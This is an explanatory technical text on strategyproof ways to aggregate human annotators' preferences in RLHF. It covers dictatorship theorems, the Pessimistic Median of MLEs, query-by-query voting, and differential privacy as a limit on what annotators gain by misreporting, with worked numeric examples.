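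Duple rules could still select the shared output, so the proof includes many outputs that could be the shared one. Each duple rule can select at most two of them, so if there are 200, at least one wins with probability at most 1 percent. When that one is the shared output, average welfare is at most about 0.11.

The proof has a gap because it treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship. A rule that draws an annotator at random and then tosses a coin between that annotator's top two outputs is also strategyproof, and in the ten-annotator case it selects the shared output half the time, for an average welfare of about 0.55. A modified case closes the gap. Each annotator has 99 private outputs worth almost 1 and ranks the shared output hundredth, though it is still worth almost 1. A strategyproof unilateral rule that treats all outputs alike cannot give an output a better chance than one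 the chosen annotator ranks above it, so the shared output wins at most 1 percent of the time and average welfare is at most about 0.11. If the rule favours particular outputs, the same limit holds on average over all the ways of assigning outputs to the private and shared roles, so it holds for at least one assignment.

The argument is weaker for randomized rules that also use strength of preference. The proof gives each ranking one fixed set of utilities, so it shows only that people with exactly those utilities have no reason to lie. Two people who rank A, B, C can disagree about lotteries. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, someone who values B at 0.99 prefers B to a coin toss between A and C, while someone who values B at 0.01 prefers the coin toss. As Lederer notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires that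 nobody can gain by lying, whatever their utilities. Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows for strength of preference but assumes finitely many possible reports, whereas annotators in this model choose among infinitely many sets of weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes the full characterization of strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected utility as a long-standing open problem. The $1/k$ limit therefore holds for rules without chance and for lotteries based on rankings, but this proof does not fully establish it for lotteries that use strength of preference.

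### Why $1/k$ is the best guarantee

If no utility is negative, a random dictatorship with equal chances always achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare, so no tighter limit is possible. Let $\pi^*$ be the model with the highest welfare and $\pi_i$ annotator $i$'s favourite model. Annotator $i$ likes $\pi_i$ at least as much as $\pi^*$, and nobody else's utility is below zero, so

$$W(\pi_i) \ge \frac{1}{k}J_i(\pi_i) \ge \frac{1}{k}J_i(\pi^*).$$

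Each annotator has a $1/k$ chance of being the dictator. Averaging over the draw gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} W(\pi_i) \ge \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_i(\pi^*) = \frac{1}{k}W(\pi^*).$$

Choosing the dictator by lottery matters because a fixed dictator who barely cares about the result could pick a model worth almost nothing to anyone, even though another model would be worth a great deal to everyone else.

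The guarantee improves when annotators share tastes. If they form $g$ equally large groups with identical preferences within each group, the drawn person's whole group benefits, and the same calculation gives at least $1/g$ of the best welfare. A thousand annotators split evenly among four tastes are therefore guaranteed at least a quarter of the best welfare, compared with a thousandth under the general guarantee.

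### When utilities can be negative

*Algorithmic Impact* reaches a more negative conclusion, that a random dictatorship can lose any share of the best achievable welfare. This holds for any lottery weights, provided that the model's behaviour can vary in at least two independent ways and that welfare counts more than one person. The paper measures utility from a different baseline, where a model scores zero if it does as well for an annotator as a random choice between two answers, and less than zero if it does worse.

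The welfare loss arises when a few people feel strongly and a large majority leans weakly the other way. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" to one question. Compared with a coin toss, "yes" is worth 10 to one annotator and −1 to each of the other nine, and "no" has the opposite values. "Yes" has the higher total value by a small margin, but a random dictatorship selects "no" 90 percent of the time.

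| Starting point for utility | Average for yes | Average for no | Random dictatorship | Ratio to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.8 |
| Each annotator's worse answer | 2 | 1.8 | 1.82 | 0.91 |

The second row describes the same people and the same answers, with only the zero point moved, so that yes is worth 20 to the first annotator and no is worth 2 to each of the others. The lottery loses 0.18 in both rows, which is a small share of the best average utility in the second row (2) but more than all of it in the first (0.1). The proof of the $1/k$ guarantee fails in the first row because it assumes that the other annotators' utilities cannot make the average negative.

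The two results are therefore consistent. The limit of Kleine Buening and colleagues still applies when utilities can be negative, since a rule that may face negative utilities must also handle cases without them, but a random dictatorship is no longer guaranteed to reach it. A developer's choice of zero point matters. Measuring utility from the worst answer suits a case where any model is better than none, while measuring from a coin toss shows whether training has left people worse off than no training.

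### How much the worst case matters

A worst-case proof needs only one bad set of preferences. *Algorithmic Impact* also bounds the loss for the preferences that people actually have. If annotator $n$ has weights $\theta_n$ and a chance $\lambda_n$ of being the dictator, the loss is at most

$$D\sum_{n}\lambda_n\lVert\theta_n-\bar\theta\rVert,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the weights and $D$ measures how far apart the effects of two possible models can be. The loss is zero if everyone has the same weights, and the bound grows as people's weights move away from the average.

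The paper then computed the loss on its four sets of human choices, which concern kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best welfare in all four, and lost less where the average majority was larger. People mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences for kidneys and food donations, though not on their strength, and disagreed on direction in the other two. Some of the people who judged language model responses ended up worse off than under random answers, but this also happened with ordinary RLHF and with the rule that maximizes total welfare. These calculations again assume linear utilities, and they measure the welfare lost under a strategyproof rule when everyone is honest, not how much other rules would lose when people lie.

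Comparison with a manipulable rule shows that a strategyproof rule can lose welfare even when nobody intends to lie. In the case with ten annotators and a shared second choice, suppose the developer picks the output with the highest total rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The shared output wins with 9.9 points. An annotator who falsely rates it 0 lowers its total only to 8.91, still far above the total for any private favourite. This simple rule therefore achieves nearly ten times the welfare of a random dictatorship here, and no single liar can change the result. A strategyproof rule gives up this welfare because it must also prevent lies in other cases, where one report would decide the winner.

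The theorems also assume that annotators could have any preferences. Some restrictions on preferences allow better strategyproof rules. For example, the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. Other restrictions don't help. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, considered only cases in which no option is unanimously preferred to another, and still found that a strategyproof rule with three or more possible winners must be a dictatorship. Assuming linear utilities doesn't help much by itself either, because the proof for RLHF gives each output its own feature. Four features are enough for the version about rules that don't use chance. Real reward models have far fewer features than outputs, which rules out many combinations of preferences, but a developer would need to know that the excluded combinations are the harmful ones.

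Payments would also change the problem, because these proofs assume that annotators care only about the trained model. If the developer could charge annotators for the losses they impose on others, one who replaced the shared output with a private favourite would gain 0.01 and owe 8.91, so nobody would do it.

Strategyproofness also protects against annotators who know every other report and how the developer will combine them, which few real annotators do. A weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honest reporting be an annotator's best choice on average, given what they believe about the others. The $1/k$ limit does not apply to rules that meet only this standard, but they depend on the developer being right about what annotators believe.

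## Aggregation rules that resist misreporting without payments

A developer can use better rules without payments if they can make stronger assumptions than the previous section's proofs do about annotators' preferences or what the model can do.

### The median, from one line to many features

*On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that the median belongs to a family of strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences on a line. In each rule, the developer adds fixed ballots to the annotators' reports and takes the median of the combined set. With the five ratings from the earlier example (4, 5, 5, 6 and 10), four fixed ballots at 0 make the rule pick the lowest rating, four at 10 make it pick the highest, and two at each end give the ordinary median of 5. Nobody gains by lying under any of these rules, because a fixed ballot acts like one more annotator whose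 report never changes. Moulin also proved that these are the only strategyproof rules that use only each person's favourite point, treat everyone alike and never pick a point that everyone would want to move in the same direction.

When models differ in several respects, taking a separate median for each, called the coordinate-wise median, resists misreporting only if people's wishes about one respect don't depend on another. Suppose annotators choose a length and a technical depth for answers, each from 0 to 10. One annotator's favourite is a short, simple answer at (2, 2), but they dislike a mismatch between length and depth most of all. If the other reports fix the depth at 8, this annotator would prefer a length of 8 to a length of 2, and may gain by reporting a length of 8. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites a 2002 result by Dutta, Peters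 and Sen that random dictatorship is again the only strategyproof option for this richer kind of single-peaked preference.

*Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extends the median to regression. A learner fits a function to labels from several people, each of whom wants the function to come close to their own labels. Under mild conditions, people have no reason to lie if each supplies one label and the learner minimizes absolute error. When the function is a constant, this method gives the median.

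When people supply several labels, minimizing total absolute error can reward misreporting. Suppose one person's honest labels are 0, 1 and 1, and another's are 0 and 0. The constant with the smallest absolute error is 0, which leaves the first person with an error of 2. By reporting 1, 1 and 1, the first person moves the constant to 1 and cuts their true error to 1. A different rule removes this incentive by replacing each person's labels with that person's own best fit before fitting the group. If both people report honestly, the constant is then 1, so the first person has no need to lie. For constant functions, this rule is strategyproof, and its total error is at most three times the minimum.

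### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same order, individuals first and the group second, in their method for RLHF. They assume linear utilities, so each annotator has a vector of weights on $d$ known output features. There are $k$ annotators, and each labels $n$ pairs. The method has four steps:

1. For each annotator, the developer computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of the weights from that person's labels alone.
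2. Around each estimate, the developer draws a confidence set, which contains all the weights that the labels leave plausible.
3. The developer picks one weight vector from each annotator's set and takes the coordinate-wise median. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set of plausible medians.
4. The developer scores each possible model by its utility under the least favourable of these medians, and selects the model with the highest score.

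The confidence set for annotator $i$ contains every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\lVert \hat\theta_i-\theta\rVert_{\Sigma_i} \le f, \qquad f \approx \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the estimate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that some annotator's true weights fall outside their set. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ measures how much the pairs shown to annotator $i$ differed in each feature, so the set is narrower where the pairs differed more. With 100 features, 100 annotators, 10,000 labels per annotator and $\delta = 0.05$, $f$ is about 0.10.

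The fourth step, pessimism, is common in learning from a fixed dataset. It stops the developer from choosing a model that looks good only because the data on it are thin, but it also creates the only remaining incentive to misreport. Suppose the model can set a single feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and the confidence sets for two annotators' weights on that feature run from 0.4 to 0.6 and from −0.6 to −0.4. A third annotator has a true weight of 0.05 and a confidence set from −0.05 to 0.15. The median weight then lies between −0.05 and 0.15, so any setting other than 0 could be harmful, and the method chooses 0. If the third annotator labels as though the weight were 0.2, the set becomes 0.1 to 0.3, the method sets the feature to 1, and the annotator gains 0.05.

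An annotator with a true weight of 0.3 would gain nothing this way, because the honest set is already above zero. Only annotators with weak preferences gain from exaggerating, and they have little at stake. In the example, the lie even raises total welfare, since the three true weights add up to 0.05. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue more generally that an annotator's best strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, and that their limit on the welfare loss still holds if annotators exaggerate.

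### Why the features must fill a box

The method is approximately strategyproof only if the average features that a model can produce form a hyperrectangle, meaning that the developer can set each average feature anywhere in its range, whatever the values of the others.

Without a box, annotators can manipulate the coordinate-wise median even when the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. The earlier outputs $a$ and $b$ have features $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $(3/4, 0)$. Three annotators have weights of $(1, 0.4)$, $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, so the median is $(0.5, 0.4)$, which favors $a$. Annotator 1 prefers $b$ and reports $(1, -1)$, which moves the median to $(0.5, 0)$ and changes the chosen output to $b$.

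| Output | Annotator 1's true utility | Score under the honest median | Score after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| $b$ | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The lie changes the choice from $a$ to $b$. Annotator 1 likes the second feature but pretends to dislike it, because giving it up is the only way to get more of the first.

Now suppose the model could combine any amount of the first feature up to 3/4 with any amount of the second up to 1/2. Both medians are positive, so the developer would choose $(3/4, 1/2)$, which is annotator 1's favourite. Lying about the second feature could only reduce how much of it the developer chooses.

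The general proof uses the same idea. When the feasible set is a box, the best model sets each feature to the top of its range if the median weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. An annotator who wants more of a feature already has the maximum if the median is positive. If the median is negative even though this annotator reported a positive weight, reporting a larger one doesn't change the median. With exact weights, the method is therefore fully strategyproof and amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

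The box is also why the method avoids the $1/k$ limit on welfare. The proof of that limit gives every output its own feature. Because the outputs' probabilities add up to 1, more of one feature always means less of the others, so no box is possible. Real features often conflict as well. For example, a model can't make its answers both as short and as thorough as possible.

### What the two bounds promise

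Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ gains at most

$$\text{constant}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how well annotator $i$'s comparisons cover the models that the developer could train. It is large if some possible model relies on features that hardly varied in those comparisons. Standard results for learning from a fixed dataset need good coverage only of the best model, but a liar might steer the developer toward any model, so this bound needs coverage of all of them. Annotators can't change $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on their labels.

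With 100 features and 10,000 labels per person, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1. The full bound is larger because $\kappa_i$ also grows with the number of features. If every feature runs from −1 to 1, $\kappa_i$ is at least $\sqrt{d}/2 = 5$, so the bound is at least 0.5 before the constant. An annotator who cares about only one feature, with a weight of 1, has utilities between −1 and 1, so 0.5 is a quarter of the range.

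The constant also depends on how strong preferences can be. It includes a factor of about 5 if scores stay between −1 and 1, and about 150 if they range from −5 to 5. When an annotator almost always chooses the same output, the labels reveal the direction of the preference but little about its strength.

A second theorem limits the welfare lost compared with the best model. If everyone is honest, the loss is at most of the order of

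$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a coverage coefficient for the best model. The first term is the price of using the median instead of the average, and the second comes from estimating the weights. With 100 features and 100 annotators, the first term is 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 annotators, so the guarantee needs far more annotators than features.

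The second term grows with the number of annotators. With 100 annotators and 10,000 labels each, it is 10. With 10,000 annotators, each would have to supply a trillion labels to bring it down to 0.1. Much of this may come from the proof, which adds up the estimation errors of all $k$ annotators. A median can't move by more than the largest change in any of its inputs, so a tighter argument could replace the factor $k$ with about $\sqrt d$ when everyone's comparisons cover the features evenly. Reaching 0.1 would still require about a million labels per person. The bounds are more useful for problems with few features. With 5 features, for example, 500 annotators reduce the first term to 0.1.

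The first term has a more serious problem, because the proof assumes only that annotators' weights are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails, and concludes that their median approaches their average as more people join. This is true if the distribution is symmetric, but not if it is lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, 80 percent of users mildly dislike the information and 20 percent need it badly. The median stays negative and the average positive however many users take part, so the method would leave the grant out. The loss therefore shrinks toward zero only if the median and the average have the same sign on each feature.

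### Voting query by query

*Algorithmic Impact* (2026) describes a model by its effects on people instead of its internal settings. Each query has two answers, and the model gives the first with some probability. For each query, the paper multiplies the difference between the answers' features (first minus second) by that probability minus one half. The average of these products over all queries is the model's impact, a list with one number for each feature. An annotator's utility, relative to choosing between the answers by coin toss, is the sum of these numbers weighted by the annotator's preferences.

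Suppose users send two queries equally often. On both queries, the first answer is one point briefer than the second. On query 2, it is also one point less cautious. Three annotators have the following weights on brevity and caution.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Preferred answer to query 1 | First | First | Second |
| Preferred answer to query 2 | First | Second | Second |
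| Utility under majority vote | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Utility under a lottery over annotators | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

A majority vote on each query selects the first answer to query 1 and the second answer to query 2. The impact is (0, 0.25), so brevity does not change and caution increases. As with pooled RLHF with noise-free labels, the vote is strategyproof because each vote affects only its own query and only the preferred side counts. The developer could also require a two-thirds majority, or set the probability of each answer equal to its share of the vote. Any rule works as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always wins.

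Setting the probabilities by vote share gives the same result as a random dictatorship. The developer could run the lottery by training a separate model for each annotator and picking one at random, but one model is enough. In the example, the lottery picks the first answer with probability 2/3 on query 1 and 1/3 on query 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model with weights of about 0.69 on brevity and 1.39 on caution produces these probabilities.

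With many queries and few features, a single model can't match the lottery on every query, but like pooled RLHF it can match the lottery's average impact on each feature, which is enough when utilities are linear. The match is exact if the lottery's impact lies strictly inside the set of achievable impacts. On the edge of that set, for example when everyone agrees about every query, the model only approaches the lottery's impact as its weights grow without limit, so a developer who caps the size of the weights has to accept a small gap.

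Majority voting gives three times as much total utility as the lottery in this example, and it happens to match the welfare optimum. The lottery protects minorities better. In the Pell Grant example, the answers never mention the grant under majority voting, while 20 percent of the relevant answers mention it under the lottery.

### Why linear preferences allow more than dictatorship

A rule is strategyproof if and only if it always gives each annotator their favourite model from a menu, which is the set of models they could bring about given the other annotators' reports. In a majority vote on one query, the menu contains both answers if the other votes are tied and only one otherwise.

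The dictatorship theorems show that preventing misreporting without payments is nearly impossible when people can have any preferences. Suppose an annotator most prefers formal answers to both of two queries, then informal answers to both, and likes a mixture least. If the others are sure to choose an informal answer to the second query, the annotator does best by voting for an informal answer to the first, even though their favourite outcome has a formal one. Linear utilities rule out such preferences because the value of an answer to one query doesn't depend on the answer to another. A person can therefore vote honestly on each query without knowing the other results.

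The $1/k$ limit holds even with linear utilities, so linearity alone isn't sufficient. Voting query by query avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because each query has only two answers, and the Pessimistic Median avoids it because, in a box, each feature has only two settings that matter. Both approaches split one large decision into many separate two-way votes. But a language model has an enormous number of possible answers to each prompt, and annotators can manipulate a majority vote among three or more answers. Picking one annotator at random remains strategyproof for any number of answers.

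### How the approaches compare

| | Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Voting query by query | Annotator drawn by lot, in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the model | Can combine features in any proportions | Chooses between two answers to each query | Chooses between two answers to each query |
| What the developer must know | Which labels came from whom | Each annotator's preferences and the mix of queries | Each annotator's preferences and the mix of queries |
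| What one annotator can still gain | A limited amount, by exaggerating weak preferences | Nothing, if the developer knows the reported preferences exactly | Nothing, if the developer knows the reported preferences exactly |
| Welfare with many honest annotators | Near the best if median and average preferences agree | Near the best if majorities agree with the average preference | Can fall far below the best |

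The two "nothing" entries assume that the developer reads each person's preferences without error, because *Algorithmic Impact* sets aside the problem of estimating them from labels. When the developer has to estimate preferences from labels, annotators can again gain by exaggerating. If an annotator's true scores for two answers differ by 0.2, honest labels favour the better answer about 55 percent of the time. If the developer takes the majority of 25 such labels as the annotator's vote, that vote is wrong about 31 percent of the time. The annotator can remove this risk by always labelling in favour of the better answer. As in the Pessimistic Median, the stakes are small when the preference is weak, but no theorem yet limits the gain for voting query by query.

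Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards for future work, and the usual fix of adding features works badly with their method. If a developer adds the square of length as a feature, the model cannot set length and squared length independently, because an answer of maximum length also has the maximum squared length. The achievable feature values then no longer form the box that their proof requires.

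Adding features does no such harm when people vote query by query, but it makes each person's preferences harder to learn. *Algorithmic Impact* tested adding all 190 pairwise products of the 20 original features on choices about trolley problems. With an average of 69 comparisons per annotator, log loss on new choices nearly doubled, from 1.005 to 1.976. The guarantees are exact only if the developer keeps the model's internal representation fixed and trains a linear layer on top of it. Ordinary RLHF also changes the representation, so in practice the guarantees are approximate.

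Neither set of theorems covers annotators who coordinate. Suppose three annotators vote on two features that the model can set to 1 or −1, and their weights are (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−3, −3). If everyone votes honestly, the majority sets both features to −1, and the first two annotators get −2 each. If those two instead agree to vote for 1 on both features, both features are set to 1 and they get 2 each. The third annotator's payoff falls from 6 to −6, and total welfare falls from 2 to −2. The same trade works under query-by-query voting. It also works under the lottery, where the two can agree that whichever of them is drawn will choose 1 for both features.

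Such a deal is hard to enforce because honest voting is still each annotator's best choice, whatever the other does. If the second annotator keeps the deal, the first gets 4 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. One person who controls both accounts has no incentive to break the deal, so the developer has to check that each account belongs to a different person.

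## Differential privacy as a limit on what misreporting can gain

The median and query-by-query voting resist misreporting only under strong assumptions about annotators' preferences and what the model can do. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee that holds for any preferences. It limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Computer scientists developed it to stop outsiders from working out that person's data, but it also limits what the person can gain by lying.

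### From privacy to incentives

A private training procedure has to be partly random. Let $M(D)$ be the model it produces from everyone's feedback $D$, and let $D'$ be the same feedback except that one annotator has changed any number of their labels. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private for annotators if, for all such $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in E].$$

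In this section $\varepsilon$ measures privacy, and the limit on the gain from lying is a separate number derived from it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the finished model will recommend a certain product if everyone labels honestly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one annotator cannot raise that chance above about 11 percent, whatever labels they submit.

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, used this property to limit the incentive to lie. Put an annotator's utility on a scale from 0 for the worst possible model to 1 for the best. Expected utility is an average weighted by probabilities, and a lie can multiply each probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $U_{\text{truth}}$ and $U_{\text{lie}}$ are the annotator's expected utilities from honest and false labels, then

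$$U_{\text{lie}} - U_{\text{truth}} \le (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,U_{\text{truth}} \le e^{\varepsilon}-1.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an annotator can gain at most 0.105 by misreporting. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound is 1.72, which is more than the whole scale, so it places no useful limit on the gain.

This simple bound is loose because it doesn't account for probabilities adding up to 1. A lie that makes some models more likely must make others less likely, and privacy limits both changes. Using both limits lowers the bound on the gain to $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.46 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

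The proof makes no assumption about what the annotator wants. Utilities need not be linear, the model can have any number of answers to each prompt, and its features need not form a box, which the Pessimistic Median's approximate guarantee requires. But the bound is proportional to what the annotator has at stake. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a contractor who would pay \$10 to get the best model instead of the worst can gain at most 50 cents by lying, while a company that stands to make \$1 million if the model recommends its product could gain up to \$50,000.

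### Groups and single labels

If $m$ annotators lie together, their lies amount to $m$ changes, each to one person's labels. Every change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $m\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the bound. The same applies to one person with $m$ accounts.

| $\varepsilon$ per annotator | Simple bound, one liar | Sharper bound, one liar | Sharper bound, ten liars together |
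|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 | above 0.99 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |
| 8 | 2,980 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Under the voting rules in the previous section, two annotators who traded votes could reverse the outcome. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two annotators who coordinate can gain at most 0.10 each, and this limit rises gradually as more annotators coordinate.

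The same arithmetic applies when a developer protects single labels. If changing one label multiplies any probability by at most $e^{0.1}$, an annotator who supplies 50 labels can multiply it by up to $e^{5}$, and the bound on their gain is 0.99. Most work on private preference training protects single labels or records, so its $\varepsilon$ values understate how much one annotator could influence the model.

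### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's basic example, the exponential mechanism, chooses among a list of candidate models at random but strongly favours those with high ratings. Each annotator rates every candidate from 0 to 1. If $T(s)$ is the total rating of candidate $s$, the developer selects it with probability

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon T(s)/2}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\varepsilon T(s')/2}}.$$

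One annotator can change any total by at most 1. This changes the numerator and the denominator each by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so the probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

The exponential mechanism does well in the earlier case of private favourites and a shared second choice, where requiring exact strategyproofness reduced average utility. With ten annotators and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it selects the shared output only 13 to 14 percent of the time, and average utility is about 0.22, compared with 0.1 for a random dictatorship. With 1,000 annotators, it selects the shared output almost every time, and average utility is 0.99, compared with 0.001 for a random dictatorship. The theorems that rule out such results apply only to rules under which nobody can gain anything by lying.

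Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, reproduce the general limit on the welfare lost when everyone is honest. With $k$ annotators and $S$ candidates, the expected average utility falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{4}{k\varepsilon}\ln\left(\frac{k\varepsilon S}{2}\right).$$

With ten candidates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.25 for 1,000 annotators and 0.03 for 10,000. The number of candidates matters only through its logarithm, but a language model can vary in a great many ways. A developer choosing among ten settings for each of 100 features would have $10^{100}$ candidates. The limit would then be 0.95 for 10,000 annotators, which is nearly useless, and 0.01 for a million. The developer also couldn't score that many candidates one by one, so private training of real models adds noise to the labels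 or to the training steps instead.

### Small gains from lying can add up

The privacy inequality also limits the gain from telling the truth. If a lie can gain an annotator at most 0.05, then switching from a lie to the truth can also gain at most 0.05. Nissim and colleagues object that all reports are therefore nearly optimal, so truth-telling has no particular advantage. An annotator who wants to save effort has even less reason to read the outputs carefully, because careful labels barely affect the model the annotator gets.

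Lying can even be strictly better for everyone who does it. Suppose 1,000 annotators use the exponential mechanism with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to choose between two models.

| | 600 annotators | 400 annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility of model A | 0.5 | 1 | 700 |
| True utility of model B | 0.6 | 0 | 360 |
| Rating of A if the 600 exaggerate | 0 | 1 | 400 |
| Rating of B if the 600 exaggerate | 1 | 0 | 600 |

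If everyone is honest, the mechanism almost certainly selects A. An annotator who mildly prefers B gains less than a billionth of a point by exaggerating, but the gain is positive whatever the others do, so these annotators don't need to coordinate. If all 600 of them exaggerate, the mechanism almost certainly selects B, and average utility falls from 0.70 to 0.36. For a group this large, the guarantee puts no meaningful limit on what the group can gain.

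Nissim and colleagues give a similar example with a seller who uses the exponential mechanism to choose a price of 0.5 or 1 for a digital product. A buyer who claims to value the product at just over 0.5 makes the lower price more likely, so understating is always a buyer's best choice. If every buyer would in fact pay 1, the seller earns about half the possible revenue.

People who can gain so little by misreporting may well answer honestly out of habit or conscience. The theorem doesn't show that they have an incentive to, however, so a developer who relies on it has to assume they have some other motive to be honest.

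### Adding a small chance of punishment

Nissim and colleagues' remedy is to penalize lying. With probability $1-q$, the developer runs the exponential mechanism. With small probability $q$, the developer instead picks an outcome at random, ignoring the reports, and holds each participant to the choice that would suit them best according to their own report. This rule sometimes leaves liars with a choice they don't want, but honest participants lose nothing from it.

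Their example is a government that can fund two of three retraining programmes and asks people to rank them. Suppose someone truly ranks the programmes P, Q, R but reports P, R, Q to reduce the chance that Q gets funded instead of P. If the random draw funds Q and R, the government assigns this person to R, their last choice. Suppose a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 1/2 and a last choice 0. The person then loses 1/2 in one random draw out of three, and since the random draw is used with probability $q$, the average loss is $q/6$. Under the exponential mechanism, the person gains at most $2\varepsilon$ by lying, a simplified bound that holds for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. Honesty is therefore strictly best if $q$ is at least $12\varepsilon$.

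With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the government would use the random draw 6 percent of the time. For 100,000 participants, average utility would be within about 0.11 of the best, including the losses from both parts of the rule. Nissim and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks toward zero roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ as the population grows. Both parts are necessary. Without privacy, a single lie could gain almost the whole scale, and a small chance of punishment wouldn't outweigh that gain.

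The remedy is hard to apply to RLHF because the developer needs a way to hold people to their reports. A developer could occasionally give each annotator a version of the model fitted to the preferences they reported. This would deter annotators who plan to use the model themselves, but not contractors who will never use it or annotators who want to change what other people read.

A random dictatorship, which lets a randomly chosen annotator decide, also punishes lies, without imposing any commitment on annotators. But Nissim and colleagues note that the punishment shrinks as the population grows, because each person has only a $1/k$ chance of being chosen. If the chosen person loses at least $\gamma$ by lying, the condition for honesty becomes $q\gamma/k \ge 2\varepsilon$. Since $q$ and $\gamma$ are at most 1, $k\varepsilon$ can be at most 1/2. The exponential mechanism would then be at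 most 28 percent more likely to select the best model than the worst, which is hardly better than picking one at random.

### What private preference training costs

Researchers have mostly studied private preference training to protect people's data. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) protects each label with randomized response, a technique from survey research. Before the developer sees a label, a random device flips it with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is 27 percent at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 47.5 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The developer knows the flipping rate and corrects for it when fitting the reward model. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the same flipping rule to RLHF with the usual KL penalty on drift.

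For a linear reward model with $d$ features and $N$ labels in total, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the extra error in the estimated weights is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

Without privacy, the error is on the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$. Leaving out constants, privacy therefore adds about 0.6 times this error at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 9.5 times at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Privacy adds less error if the developer sees the true labels and adds noise during the fitting, because the extra error then falls in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. With enough labels, protecting single labels this way reduces accuracy very little.

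Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the whole record (the prompt, both answers and the label). This suits users who write their own prompts, since they could try to steer the model through the prompt as well as the label. Cho and Sun add noise only while fitting the reward model, then use that model to rank answers from the starting model. Because later steps don't use the raw data again, the privacy guarantee and the limit on gains from lying both carry over to the result. In tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, their method outperformed earlier private methods at every privacy level they tried. But the guarantee covers one record, so it is again 50 times weaker for an annotator who supplies 50 records.

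*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all of one person's labels together, which is the unit that matters for incentives. The paper first shows why randomized response works badly here. To give a person with 50 labels a total $\varepsilon$ of 3, each label can have an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.06, so randomized response keeps the true label just 51.5 percent of the time. Asking each person for more labels increases the error.

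Their own method computes each person's average influence on a training step, drops people whose influence differs sharply from most others', averages the rest and adds noise to the result. It needs less noise because the remaining influences are similar. Dropping outliers may also exclude honest people with unusual views, whose labels a developer may particularly want when the aim is to represent a population.

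Zhang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 annotators and 50 labels from each. GPT-4 judged whether the trained model's summaries beat those of the model before preference training. At $\varepsilon = 3$, every private method won less than half the time, so training on the preference data made the model worse. With Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model, their method's win rate rose from 39 percent at $\varepsilon = 3$ to 63 percent at $\varepsilon = 8$.

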